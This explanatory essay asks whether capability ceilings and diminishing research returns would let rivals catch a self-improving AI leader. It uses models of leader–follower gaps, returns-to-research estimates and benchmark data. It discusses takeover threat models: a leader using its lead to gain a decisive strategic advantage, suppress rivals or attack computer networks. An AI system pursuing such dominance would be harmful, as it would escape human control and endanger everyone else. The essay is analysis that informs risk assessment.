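# Capability Ceilings and Whether Followers Could Catch a Self-Improving AI Leader

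## The argument that a ceiling would let followers catch up

Self-improvement is the use of AI systems to do the research that makes their successors more capable. Researchers at an AI developer invent training methods, write code, run experiments and choose what to try next. If AI systems come to do all of that, each new system can help build a better one, and progress no longer depends on how many good researchers the developer can hire.

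The first developer to automate its AI research might leave the others behind. Suppose it does so six months before its nearest rival. Its AI systems find better training algorithms and data, the developer uses them to train a new model, and that model takes over the search. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that each round takes about three months, because that is roughly how long a new model takes to train, though improvements made after training come faster. The leader would therefore complete about two rounds before the rival starts its first. If each round is also quicker or more productive than the last, a modest head start could grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination.

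The catch-up argument gives a reason to doubt that a self-improving AI's lead would last. The leader would be the first to run out of easy improvements and reach limits on further progress, and followers would narrow the gap as it slowed. Much of this is plausible, but the conclusion also depends on a premise about timing that is easy to overlook.

### The terms

The leader is the developer whose AI is most capable at a given time. A follower is any developer behind it that is still advancing, so a laboratory that has stopped training models is not a follower.

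Developers advance by buying more chips and by getting more out of each chip. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a developer's software is five times as efficient as its rival's, its 10,000 chips give it as much effective compute as the rival would get from 50,000 of the same chips. Writers on the subject count large gains in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so six orders of magnitude is a millionfold gain.

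Fishing-out is the tendency of each further improvement in a field to take more research effort because researchers have already found the easier ones. For example, a team might need one month to halve the cost of training a model and two months to halve it again. A ceiling is the level beyond which further research or computing power adds almost nothing to a given capability. Noughts and crosses has a low ceiling, since a program that never loses has almost nothing left to gain. Progress towards a ceiling often follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens near the limit. A rumour spreads through a school this way. At first few pupils know it, then many pass it on, and in the end hardly anyone is left to tell.

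The usual measure of fishing-out in AI is the returns to software research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient, and if *r* is 0.5, it makes software only about 1.4 times as efficient. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as much AI labour. That labour produces the next doubling sooner than the last only if *r* exceeds 1. Accelerating progress from AI improving AI software on fixed hardware is called a software intelligence explosion.

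### The premises

Laid out in full, the argument runs:

1. Each further improvement in AI costs more research effort than the one before.
2. The capabilities that matter have a ceiling.
3. The leader, being ahead, meets the rising costs and the ceiling first.
4. The followers keep advancing.
5. So the gap between the leader and the followers closes.
6. It closes before the leader has used its lead to secure something that the followers cannot undo.

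If all six hold, a self-improving leader gains no lasting decisive advantage.

The leader can keep accelerating despite fishing-out, in which each improvement is harder to find than the last. With *r* at 2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.4 times as much effort as the previous one. But the AI workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the next doubling still arrives sooner. Eventually, either the ceiling or a fall in *r* below 1 slows the leader.

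A ceiling lets followers catch up only if it is the same for everyone. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves software, designs better chips, and, with robots, builds more chips. Each loop has its own limit. A leader that has reached the software limit could use its head start to work on chips, which would raise the level at which its progress stops. A follower with the same software but worse chips would stop at a lower level.

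Whether the followers keep advancing depends partly on what they can copy. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares two cases. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, a difference he attributes to China cheaply importing knowledge that other countries had already produced. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, moved further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. AI followers could resemble either case. The leader might also use its lead to stop them from advancing.

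If all of this is true, the ceiling is shared, and followers never stall, then the gap does close, because two developers approaching the same limit must end up close together. But the first five lines are equally true whether the followers draw level in a month or in twenty years, and they don't specify how long a leader needs to make its superiority permanent. The sixth premise compares those two durations, so no amount of evidence for fishing-out or for a ceiling can establish it alone.

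### A constant lag and a changing gap

There are two ways to measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The time lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities at one moment, in a stated unit. The two measures can change quite differently over time. In a made-up case, capability runs from 0 to a ceiling of 100 points, and the leader and follower move along the same S-curve, with the follower always six months behind.

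| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 90 | 75 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 36 | 96.4 | 90 | 6.4 | 1.07 |
| 42 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 2.4 | 1.02 |

The lag is six months in every row, but the capability gap grows tenfold, peaks at about 27 points in month 21, and then shrinks to almost nothing. It shrinks only because the leader has reached the flat part of the curve. The follower copies nothing and never improves faster than the leader did at the same stage, so the shrinking gap after month 24 is not evidence that the follower has become the better researcher.

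The last column shows the leader's advantage as a ratio, which falls from the first month onward. Both columns are correct, so the claim that "the gap widens" has no meaning unless it specifies the unit.

Six months is a realistic lag by past standards. *Superintelligence 7* (2014), KatjaGrace's reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises his historical examples, in which leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom adds that in an accelerating takeoff, a project that starts just behind may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. The size of the gap depends on how long the lag is compared with the climb. If the invented curve ran six times as fast and the lag stayed at six months, the leader would be at 96 and the follower at 4 when the gap was widest.

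### Reaching the level and reaching it in time

The catch-up argument conflates the claim that followers reach the leader's level with the claim that they reach it in time to matter. In the table, followers have roughly reached the leader's level by month 42. Whether that is in time to matter depends on where the decisive capability lies and what kind of capability it is.

Some capabilities may have an absolute threshold, meaning that reaching it is decisive regardless of what rivals have. Self-replicating factories would be an example if owning the first one were enough to dominate the world, however close behind the next owner was. If such a threshold is at 60 points, the leader crosses it in month 20 and the follower in month 26, so the leader alone has the capability for six months. Progress flattens only near 100 points, so the ceiling does not shorten that interval.

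Other capabilities have a relative threshold, meaning they are decisive only while rivals are at least a certain distance behind. Skill at breaking into computers is probably like this, since its value depends on how good the defenders are. If the leader needs a margin of 20 points, it has one from about month 15 to month 27. The ceiling does help the followers here by bringing the margin back below 20 points, but only after the leader has held it for a year.

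The atomic bomb shows why reaching the leader's level and reaching it in time are separate claims. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the United States, so it did reach the level. Whether it did so in time is harder to say, because the United States never tried to use its monopoly to dominate the world. In the discussion beneath KatjaGrace's guide, two readers agreed that the Soviet Union caught up but disagreed about how much advantage the four-year lead gave. One argued that early strikes on Soviet cities could have brought domination. The other answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

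### Where the argument comes from

The scenario goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In that paragraph, Good discusses machines and humanity, but not rival developers or a limit at which the explosion stops.

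The question of rivals became central in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges able to dominate most industries. He asked what would make anyone believe in such a plan. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out to build tools for building better tools, demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968, and lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1%, and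 took Yudkowsky's figure to be above 10%.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both accepted that returns diminish at some point. Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to carry an AI close to the limits of its existing hardware, which he thought were well above human intelligence because human thinking has so many visible flaws. Hanson replied that noticing that a car's bumper is too heavy does not teach anyone to build a car. A short exchange near the end comes closest to addressing the timing premise. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

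Five years later Yudkowsky described the two outcomes as opposite extremes. In a global takeoff, developers trade their discoveries, and any that fall behind automatically get higher returns because they can buy cheaper knowledge. In a local takeoff, the leader's capacity rises sharply towards the end of its growth, and a seven-day lead becomes large enough for it to shut down or confine its competitors. He leaned towards the local version, mainly because he expected large returns from self-improvement.

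Most later sceptics have relied on diffusion. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's guide, argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that the team would only need to overpower the world's armies, not outproduce the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes a similar position, in which rivals are always only slightly less powerful than the leader and coalitions form against whoever is in front, and argues against it. On these views the leader never gets far ahead, whereas the catch-up argument allows that it may and relies on the ceiling to let the others catch up. Someone who already accepts most of Yudkowsky's picture can therefore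 still use the catch-up argument, but it implies that the danger is greatest in the middle of the curve, where the gap is widest.

Anyone judging the argument therefore has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. In what unit should one measure the gap between leader and follower?
2. How quickly do the returns to AI research fall, and when does *r* drop below 1?
3. How high is the ceiling, and do all developers share it?
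4. Which capabilities would be decisive, and how far below the ceiling do they lie?
5. Given those answers, how large is the lead at each moment, and how long does it last?
6. Did followers close up in this way when earlier technologies neared a limit?
7. What could a leader secure before the others draw level?

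## Choosing a measure of the gap between leader and follower

In the invented S-curve above, the leader's margin grew in points while it shrank as a ratio. On real measures of AI progress, a follower can close the gap in one unit while falling further behind in another for as long as both developers keep advancing.

### A fixed budget against a growing one

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a leader whose training budget grows every year with a follower that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. The follower still advances because chips get cheaper and it can use the same algorithmic improvements as the leader. No AI does research in this comparison, so it isolates the effect of money.

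They measure capability by loss. As a language model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If one model's loss is 0.20 nats lower than another's, it typically gives the right token about 1.2 times as much probability.

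From earlier work on how models improve with scale, they take the formula

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the effective compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. No amount of compute removes the last 1.7 nats. Extra compute shrinks the rest, the excess loss, but more and more slowly.

At the start, $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations. Each year hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much, so the follower's effective compute grows 3.92-fold. The leader gets the same two gains and also raises its spending 3.57-fold, for a total of 14-fold. Both begin with an excess loss of 0.85 nats, and after t years

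gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

At first the leader's loss falls faster, so the gap widens. But each developer's loss falls at a speed proportional to the excess it has left, and the leader uses up its excess sooner. The gap is widest at the moment when both losses are falling equally fast, which is when

3.57^(0.155t) = ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92 ≈ 1.93

t = ln 1.93 ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

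The same formula also gives the gap in other units:

| Year | Gap in loss (nats) | Follower's excess loss ÷ leader's | Time lag (years) | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 580 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 340,000 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 52 | 9.6 | 110 billion |

Only the first of the four measures, the loss gap, converges. The follower moves along the same curve as the leader at about half the speed, so in year 20 it reaches the loss the leader had shortly after year 10. Its time lag grows every year, but the loss gap closes because the leader has little loss left to remove.

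The assumptions become less realistic in the later rows. By year 20 the leader would be spending about $113 trillion on a single model, roughly what the world now produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues report that the result hardly changes if the growth in spending slows or stops after five years. It is more sensitive to the exponent. Using an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155 increases the widest gap from 3.3 years to nine or ten. Years are counted from when the follower's budget was enough to train a state-of-the-art model, which was 2017 for a budget of $1,000. For a developer whose budget stays at the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the gap peaks in the early to mid 2020s.

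The paper gives a way to judge whether a gap of a hundredth of a nat is negligible. Suppose an ideal observer knows the probabilities that both models assign and wants to name the better model with a 5% chance of error. The number of tokens it has to read is about 2.65 divided by the gap, which comes to 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20. The paper reasonably treats this rise as a further sign of convergence. But 220 tokens is only one long paragraph, so even after 20 years an ideal observer could tell the models apart from very little text, though a human would need more.

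Loss also averages over everything people write, which can hide a rare skill. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, for instance, so a model that masters arithmetic may barely lower its average loss. The paper acknowledges this. It also leaves open whether its result applies to systems that train on data they generated or selected, because the formula describes how closely a model matches a fixed body of human text. A self-improving leader would probably train on such data.

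### What the early data showed

Gundlach and colleagues had little data to test the prediction on, and the results were mixed. For people who only run models, they compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with the best score among models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. That gap closed quickly. This agrees with another of their calculations, in which a user with a fixed budget per token can run a model that is effectively nine times larger each year, and eventually one as good as the leader's.

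This kind of convergence applies to customers on a budget, though, rather than rival developers. It also requires somebody to sell good models, and a leader might instead keep its best system for its own research.

The authors call the data inconclusive for models trained with limited resources, which is the case that matters here. They did not know how much compute each developer had used, so they substituted the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network), which developers publish only for open models. On that rough measure, the gap between small models and the best ones seemed constant or growing. The formula predicts growth at this stage for models with 7 billion parameters, whose gap should peak around 2027. But the gap in the data was widest in 2023 and 2024, and the authors concede that this falls outside their forecast if it reflects a real trend.

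### Bounded and unbounded measures

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from the same MIT group, examines which other measures behave like loss. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between two developers shrinks to zero whenever both developers' effective compute grows exponentially, no matter how much faster the leader's grows. It calls all other measures "mighty", and on these the gap may grow forever or settle at a constant size.

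Every measure with a maximum is meek. More compute never lowers the score, and the follower's compute grows without limit, so the follower's score approaches the same value as the leader's. The gap between them therefore becomes arbitrarily small. The proof doesn't show when this happens, so it neither supports nor undermines the premise about timing.

On a measure without a maximum, the gap between leader and follower shrinks toward zero if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The gap does not close if the measure grows as fast as log log C or faster, provided its growth is reasonably regular. With the growth rates above, the leader's log C rises by 2.64 a year and the follower's by 1.37, so the gap in log C widens by 1.27 every year. The leader's log C settles at 1.93 times the follower's, so the gap in log log C settles at ln 1.93, or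 about 0.66.

Log log C grows very slowly, from 3.8 to 4.5 as compute C rises from 10^20 to 10^40 operations. An unbounded measure has to grow even more slowly with compute for the gap between leader and follower to close.

Choosing a measure is difficult because the same ability can have both kinds. Suppose an answer takes many tokens and a single wrong token spoils it. When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly the excess loss multiplied by the number of tokens. To halve the error rate, a developer must halve the excess loss, which takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 90, times as much compute. The success rate is a meek measure because it can't exceed 100%. But the error rate can also be measured in orders of magnitude, or "nines", where 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. This measure is mighty because each 90-fold increase in compute adds about 0.3 of a nine, without limit.

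Task length behaves like the nines. If a task has n steps and every one of them must succeed, a system that fails on a fraction ε of steps completes the whole task half the time when n is about 0.69 ÷ ε. Here is an invented case in which the leader gains nines twice as fast as the follower, close to the ratio in the MIT formula:

| Follower's success per step | Leader's success per step | Gap in percentage points | Follower's task length (steps) | Leader's task length (steps) |
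|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9 | 7 | 69 |
| 99% | 99.99% | 0.99 | 69 | 6,900 |
| 99.9% | 99.9999% | 0.0999 | 690 | 690,000 |

The follower closes 99% of the gap in success rate, but over the same period the leader goes from handling tasks 10 times as long as the follower's to tasks 1,000 times as long.

Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers who use AI to write code and reach different but correct judgments of the same models. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check. As success rates approach 100%, she will care less which developer made her model. The other wants to hand over the longest job that the AI can finish with tolerable reliability, and he will keep finding the leader's model better.

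### Prizes, secrets and the years before convergence

A gap between leader and follower can widen for years before it closes. Fogelson and colleagues show this with data from METR, which measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete, in the time a skilled person would need. They put a leader on METR's historical trend, in which that length doubles every seven months, and moved a fixed-budget follower along the same path at 55% of the speed, starting from GPT-4 in March 2023. With their constants, the gap in success on one-hour tasks is widest in late 2026, at about 34 percentage points. On four-hour tasks it peaks around the start of 2028, at about 47 points. By 2040 both gaps are below a quarter of a point, but the gap in task length is still doubling every seven months. They present these as stylised estimates, not forecasts. The finding that matters for the catch-up argument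 is that the gap peaks later and higher on the harder task.

The classification also doesn't cover prizes that go to whoever is ahead. If a government gives a contract to the best model, the leader wins it whether its margin is 1% or 50%. The margin can shrink towards zero for decades without the follower ever winning. Luck sometimes lets a slightly weaker competitor win, and in that case the useful measure is how often each side beats the other.

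Secrecy matters more for a self-improving leader. The formulas above give both developers the full 2.8-fold yearly gain from better algorithms. Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading company may keep some of its discoveries, but argue that followers still converge in the long run as long as shared progress doesn't stop completely. That is correct, but convergence would take much longer. If the leader kept all algorithmic progress to itself and the follower gained only from cheaper hardware, the gap under the loss formula would peak at 0.55 nats in year 5.8. In year 20 it would still be 0.30 nats, about 25 times as large as with shared algorithms and larger than the widest gap in the original case.

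Other assumptions favour the leader. One is that its spending grows exponentially, which can continue only while its revenue keeps pace. Another is that the follower never raises its budget, which makes it a weaker rival than any real laboratory. The same paper notes that cheaper models with freely downloadable parameters have often matched expensive ones in less than a year.

All these results, whichever measure they use, assume that effective compute never stops growing. If it had a limit that both developers could reach, the follower would end up with as much effective compute as the leader, and the gap would close in every unit, including nines and task length. The catch-up argument needs a limit on either effective compute or capability itself. A maximum score on a test is much easier to find, but it can't substitute for either limit.

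### How a full test can look like a ceiling

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests to measure how well a system handles problems it has not seen before. On the oldest version, ARC-AGI-1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). A more capable model could beat that by at most 2.5 points, so on this test Opus 5 would look almost level with any leader, as though both had reached a capability ceiling.

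ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Opus 5 scored 30.16% on it in July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are already too high to leave room for a gap that large.

That difference is less certain than it appears from the two scores. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting. At the same setting Astra scored 54.8%, which cuts the gap from about 33 points to 25. The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, affects the scores even more, and ARC Prize does not name the one it used for Opus 5. Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the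 model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

Opus 5 may have gained just as much. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness. The company is advertising its product, and its claim does not settle how the two models compare under equal conditions. But if the claim holds up, most of the gap on ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around the models, which a follower can change far faster than it can train a new model. OpenAI had already made such a change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a threefold gain from retaining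 the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would allow general settings that any customer can use and exclude harnesses built for the test. The Decoder reports that he still saw "a potential parity issue" in letting providers use different settings. When comparing leader and follower, it makes sense to test each model in the best set-up its developer has.

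ARC-AGI-3 is also saturated at 99.9%, at least in that set-up, and ARC Prize describes the test as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals. The number of actions used can still separate models that solve every level. Astra used about 52% fewer actions per level than the typical person who completed it, and a later model could use even fewer.

Gundlach and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they converted loss into scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam. Their fitted curve levels off at 80% because no model in their data had scored higher. When they required five correct answers in a row, the maximum fell to 0.8^5, or 33%, and the leader's largest possible advantage fell with it. They note that the height of the peak in the leader's advantage follows directly from this fit. The limit therefore depends on which models were in their data.

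### Crowding on a leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses ratings from LM Arena, which have no maximum, so models cannot reach the top of the scale. LM Arena asks people to choose between two models' answers and turns the votes into ratings. The difference between two models' ratings represents the odds that people will prefer one model's answer to the other's.

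The theory treats competition as a game in which each developer divides its investment among categories such as coding, mathematics and writing. A production function, different for each developer, turns investment into capability, and developers choose the investment that gives them the highest average win rate after costs. Developers with similar production functions tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths can stay different. A proof shows that the gaps between developers shrink to zero if returns to investment fall towards zero as it accumulates and improvements go where developers are behind, in proportion to how far behind they are.

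The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, although it follows from more basic assumptions, chiefly that a trailing developer can still improve a capability at a rate related to the size of its gap. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not let followers catch up in this model. Followers must also keep an ability to improve that the leader has partly used up. Developers in the model also gain nothing from using their own AI to do research.

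The top of the rankings has clearly become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the best model and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding is not only due to the same few companies releasing more models.

Some of this could happen without any one follower gaining on the leader, because the 50th-best model moves closer to the top as more developers enter and the number of good models grows. The authors therefore also followed 12 developers through 106 flagship model releases. A developer that was 10 points further behind in a category improved by 4.8 points more in that category at its next release. Noise in the ratings would produce part of this pattern, because a developer whose model is rated too low by chance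 looks further behind and then appears to improve more. The authors estimate that noise accounts for only 1.0 to 1.4 of the 4.8 points.

This is good evidence that developers repair their weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they catch up, because the calculation gives each developer its own baseline in every category. A developer could therefore recover whenever it fell unusually far behind and still trail by 50 points on average. Differences in strengths also persisted. Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 stayed on the same side of the average in every quarter. The paper doesn't claim that competition on leaderboards caused any of this.

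Human voters may also limit the gap that ratings can show, even though the rating scale itself has no upper limit. When both answers satisfy the person who asked, the vote is close to random, and the ratings converge even if one model could do far harder work. The ratings are most informative about ordinary requests, where people can judge the answers by reading them.

### Matching the measure to the advantage

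The choice of measure should depend on what the leader would do with its superiority and what it would need to succeed. The last column below shows how each gap behaves when a follower with a fixed budget shares the leader's hardware and algorithms and neither reaches a ceiling on effective compute.

| The advantage depends on | Measure | Gap over time |
|---|---|---|
| Doing a particular task reliably | Success rate on that task | Widens, then closes |
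| Working for a long time without a fatal mistake | Task length, or errors in orders of magnitude | Keeps growing |
| Beating an opponent who responds | How often one side beats the other | Has to come from actual contests |
| Acting before anyone else can | Time lag | Keeps growing |
| Doing more work at once | Ratio of effective compute | Keeps growing |

A single project can depend on several of these. An attack on computer networks might need a reliable way in, enough computing power to attack thousands of targets at once, and a margin over the people defending them. A follower that matches the leader on the first may be far behind on the second, so an overall score would hide the part that decides the outcome.

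AI research falls mostly in the second row. It consists of long projects in which an early mistake can waste all the work that follows, and a system that completes them alone is worth much more than one that needs human help every hour. Two models that both score 98% on short puzzles could still be years apart on such projects, so evidence that followers have caught up in self-improvement would have to come from long research tasks.

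## Estimating how quickly AI research runs out of easy improvements

People mostly agree that improvements in AI get harder to find, but they disagree about how quickly this happens relative to the growth of the AI workforce looking for them.

### The growth equation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts both effects into one equation. Let S be the level of software, where a doubling means any improvement as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Let L be research labour and C the computing power available for experiments. Then

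speed of improvement in S = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent β represents fishing-out, and a higher β means that each gain slows the next one more. The exponent λ represents crowding, because twice as many researchers working in parallel usually get less than twice as much done. The weight of labour relative to experiments is α.

With full automation and fixed hardware, C stays constant and L grows in proportion to S. Dividing both sides by S gives

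growth rate of S = constant × S^(p − β), where p = λα.

Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^p, through the larger workforce, and divides it by 2^β, through the shortage of easy ideas. Progress accelerates if p is larger than β, so the returns to software research are

r = p ÷ β.

This matches the earlier definition of *r*. Suppose a human workforce doubles and software then doubles *r* times. The extra labour raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^p, but new ideas become harder to find, which lowers it by a factor of 2^(βr). These factors are equal, so growth returns to its old rate.

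Forethought's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so p is 0.3 and *r* is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3.4% less time than the last. If *r* stayed at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold gain, before progress became twice as fast.

For a given *r*, p determines how quickly the pace changes but not whether it rises or falls. Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ignores crowding and finds that with *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. With p at 0.3, each doubling would take only 9% longer. Even in the 35% case, software improves about thirtyfold within the first year if the first doubling takes a month.

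### Two developers six months apart

Suppose two developers follow the same path, the follower is always six months behind, and there is no ceiling. With *r* at 0.6 and p at 0.3, β is 0.5 and the growth rate falls as S^(−0.2). Software then grows as t^5, where t is the number of years since the leader's path began. The leader's level divided by the follower's is

(t ÷ (t − 0.5))^5.

The table compares this with two other values of *r*. In all three cases, the leader has the same software in year 1, and it is doubling about every seven weeks at that point.

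| Year | Leader ÷ follower, r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 12 | 87 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 12 | no finite value |
| 10 | 1.3 | 12 | no finite value |

Fishing-out alone brings the two together only when *r* is below 1. At 1 the ratio stays constant, and above 1 it grows, even though improvements get harder to find in all three columns. The infinite value in year 5 is impossible in practice, because *r* must fall as software nears a ceiling. Anyone whose argument relies on fishing-out without a ceiling therefore has to show that *r* is below 1 from the start.

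Even then, the leader's absolute lead in software keeps growing as the ratio between leader and follower shrinks toward one. If the leader's software in year 1 is one unit, its lead at *r* = 0.6 is about 1,300 units in year 5 and 23,000 in year 10. Its advantage in the number of AI researchers it can run also keeps growing, though as a shrinking share of the total.

The other qualification is that a low *r* erases a head start in time but not an advantage in computing power. If the leader has twice as many chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, the same equation implies that its software level will, in the long run, remain permanently at eight times the follower's.

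### From 1.4 to 1.2

The best data for estimating *r* come from computer vision between 2012 and 2022. For that field, Forethought uses a central estimate of 1.4 from the research group Epoch AI, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for related fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

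Forethought adjusts the vision figure in five steps.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models, not just cheaper ones (×2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning (×1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale of hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 |
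| Some easy gains will be gone by about 2030 (−0.5) | 1.2 |

It gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three below and above this median. This range implies a probability of about 60% that progress accelerates after full automation.

The adjustments affect the final estimate more than the data do. The first two together nearly triple the original figure, and the last three then cut the result by about 70%. For the capability step, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and uses 2. The final *r* would be about 1.02 with a factor of 1.7 and 1.5 with a factor of 2.5.

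Forethought also estimates *r* by counting only gains in how efficiently models run, not gains in capability. It gets a range of 1 to 2 and concludes that *r* above 1 is still fairly likely. But this estimate omits the last three steps in the table, which would reduce it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if they applied equally here. The case for acceleration therefore depends on smarter AI researchers, because more copies of the same AI would probably not be enough.

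The step from 4 to 3 is the most disputed. With α at 0.5, experiments count for half of the research input. If experimental computing power had grown as fast as the number of researchers, freezing it would halve *r*, and the final figure would be about 0.8. Forethought makes a smaller cut because it thinks the most valuable experiments are nearly as large as the best models. Those models have grown along with the hardware, so developers can't run more of these experiments than before, and past progress did not depend on running more of them.

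### Computing power as a bottleneck

Giving experiments more weight lowers *r* further. If they count for two-thirds of the research input, labour counts for one-third, and *r* is a third of what it would be if labour were the only input. Returns of 1.4 would fall below 0.5, and self-improvement could accelerate only if the original returns were above 3.

That calculation still assumes that a developer can always make up for missing experiments with enough extra thought. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, test this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. This is the percentage by which a firm raises its computing power per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. In the notation used above, their conditions for an explosion are:

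- If the elasticity is above 1, thought can replace experiments, and λ only has to exceed β.
- If it equals 1, *r* has to exceed 1, as in Forethought's model.
- If it is below 1, experiments eventually limit progress however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that improvements get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, since it would let even a constant number of human researchers produce an explosion.

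One study fitted two models to 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one firm in one year. The first model counts raw computing power. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, firms bought much more of it per employee, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between it and labour was 2.58. The second model counts how many experiments a firm could run at the scale of its best models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The theory rules out negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

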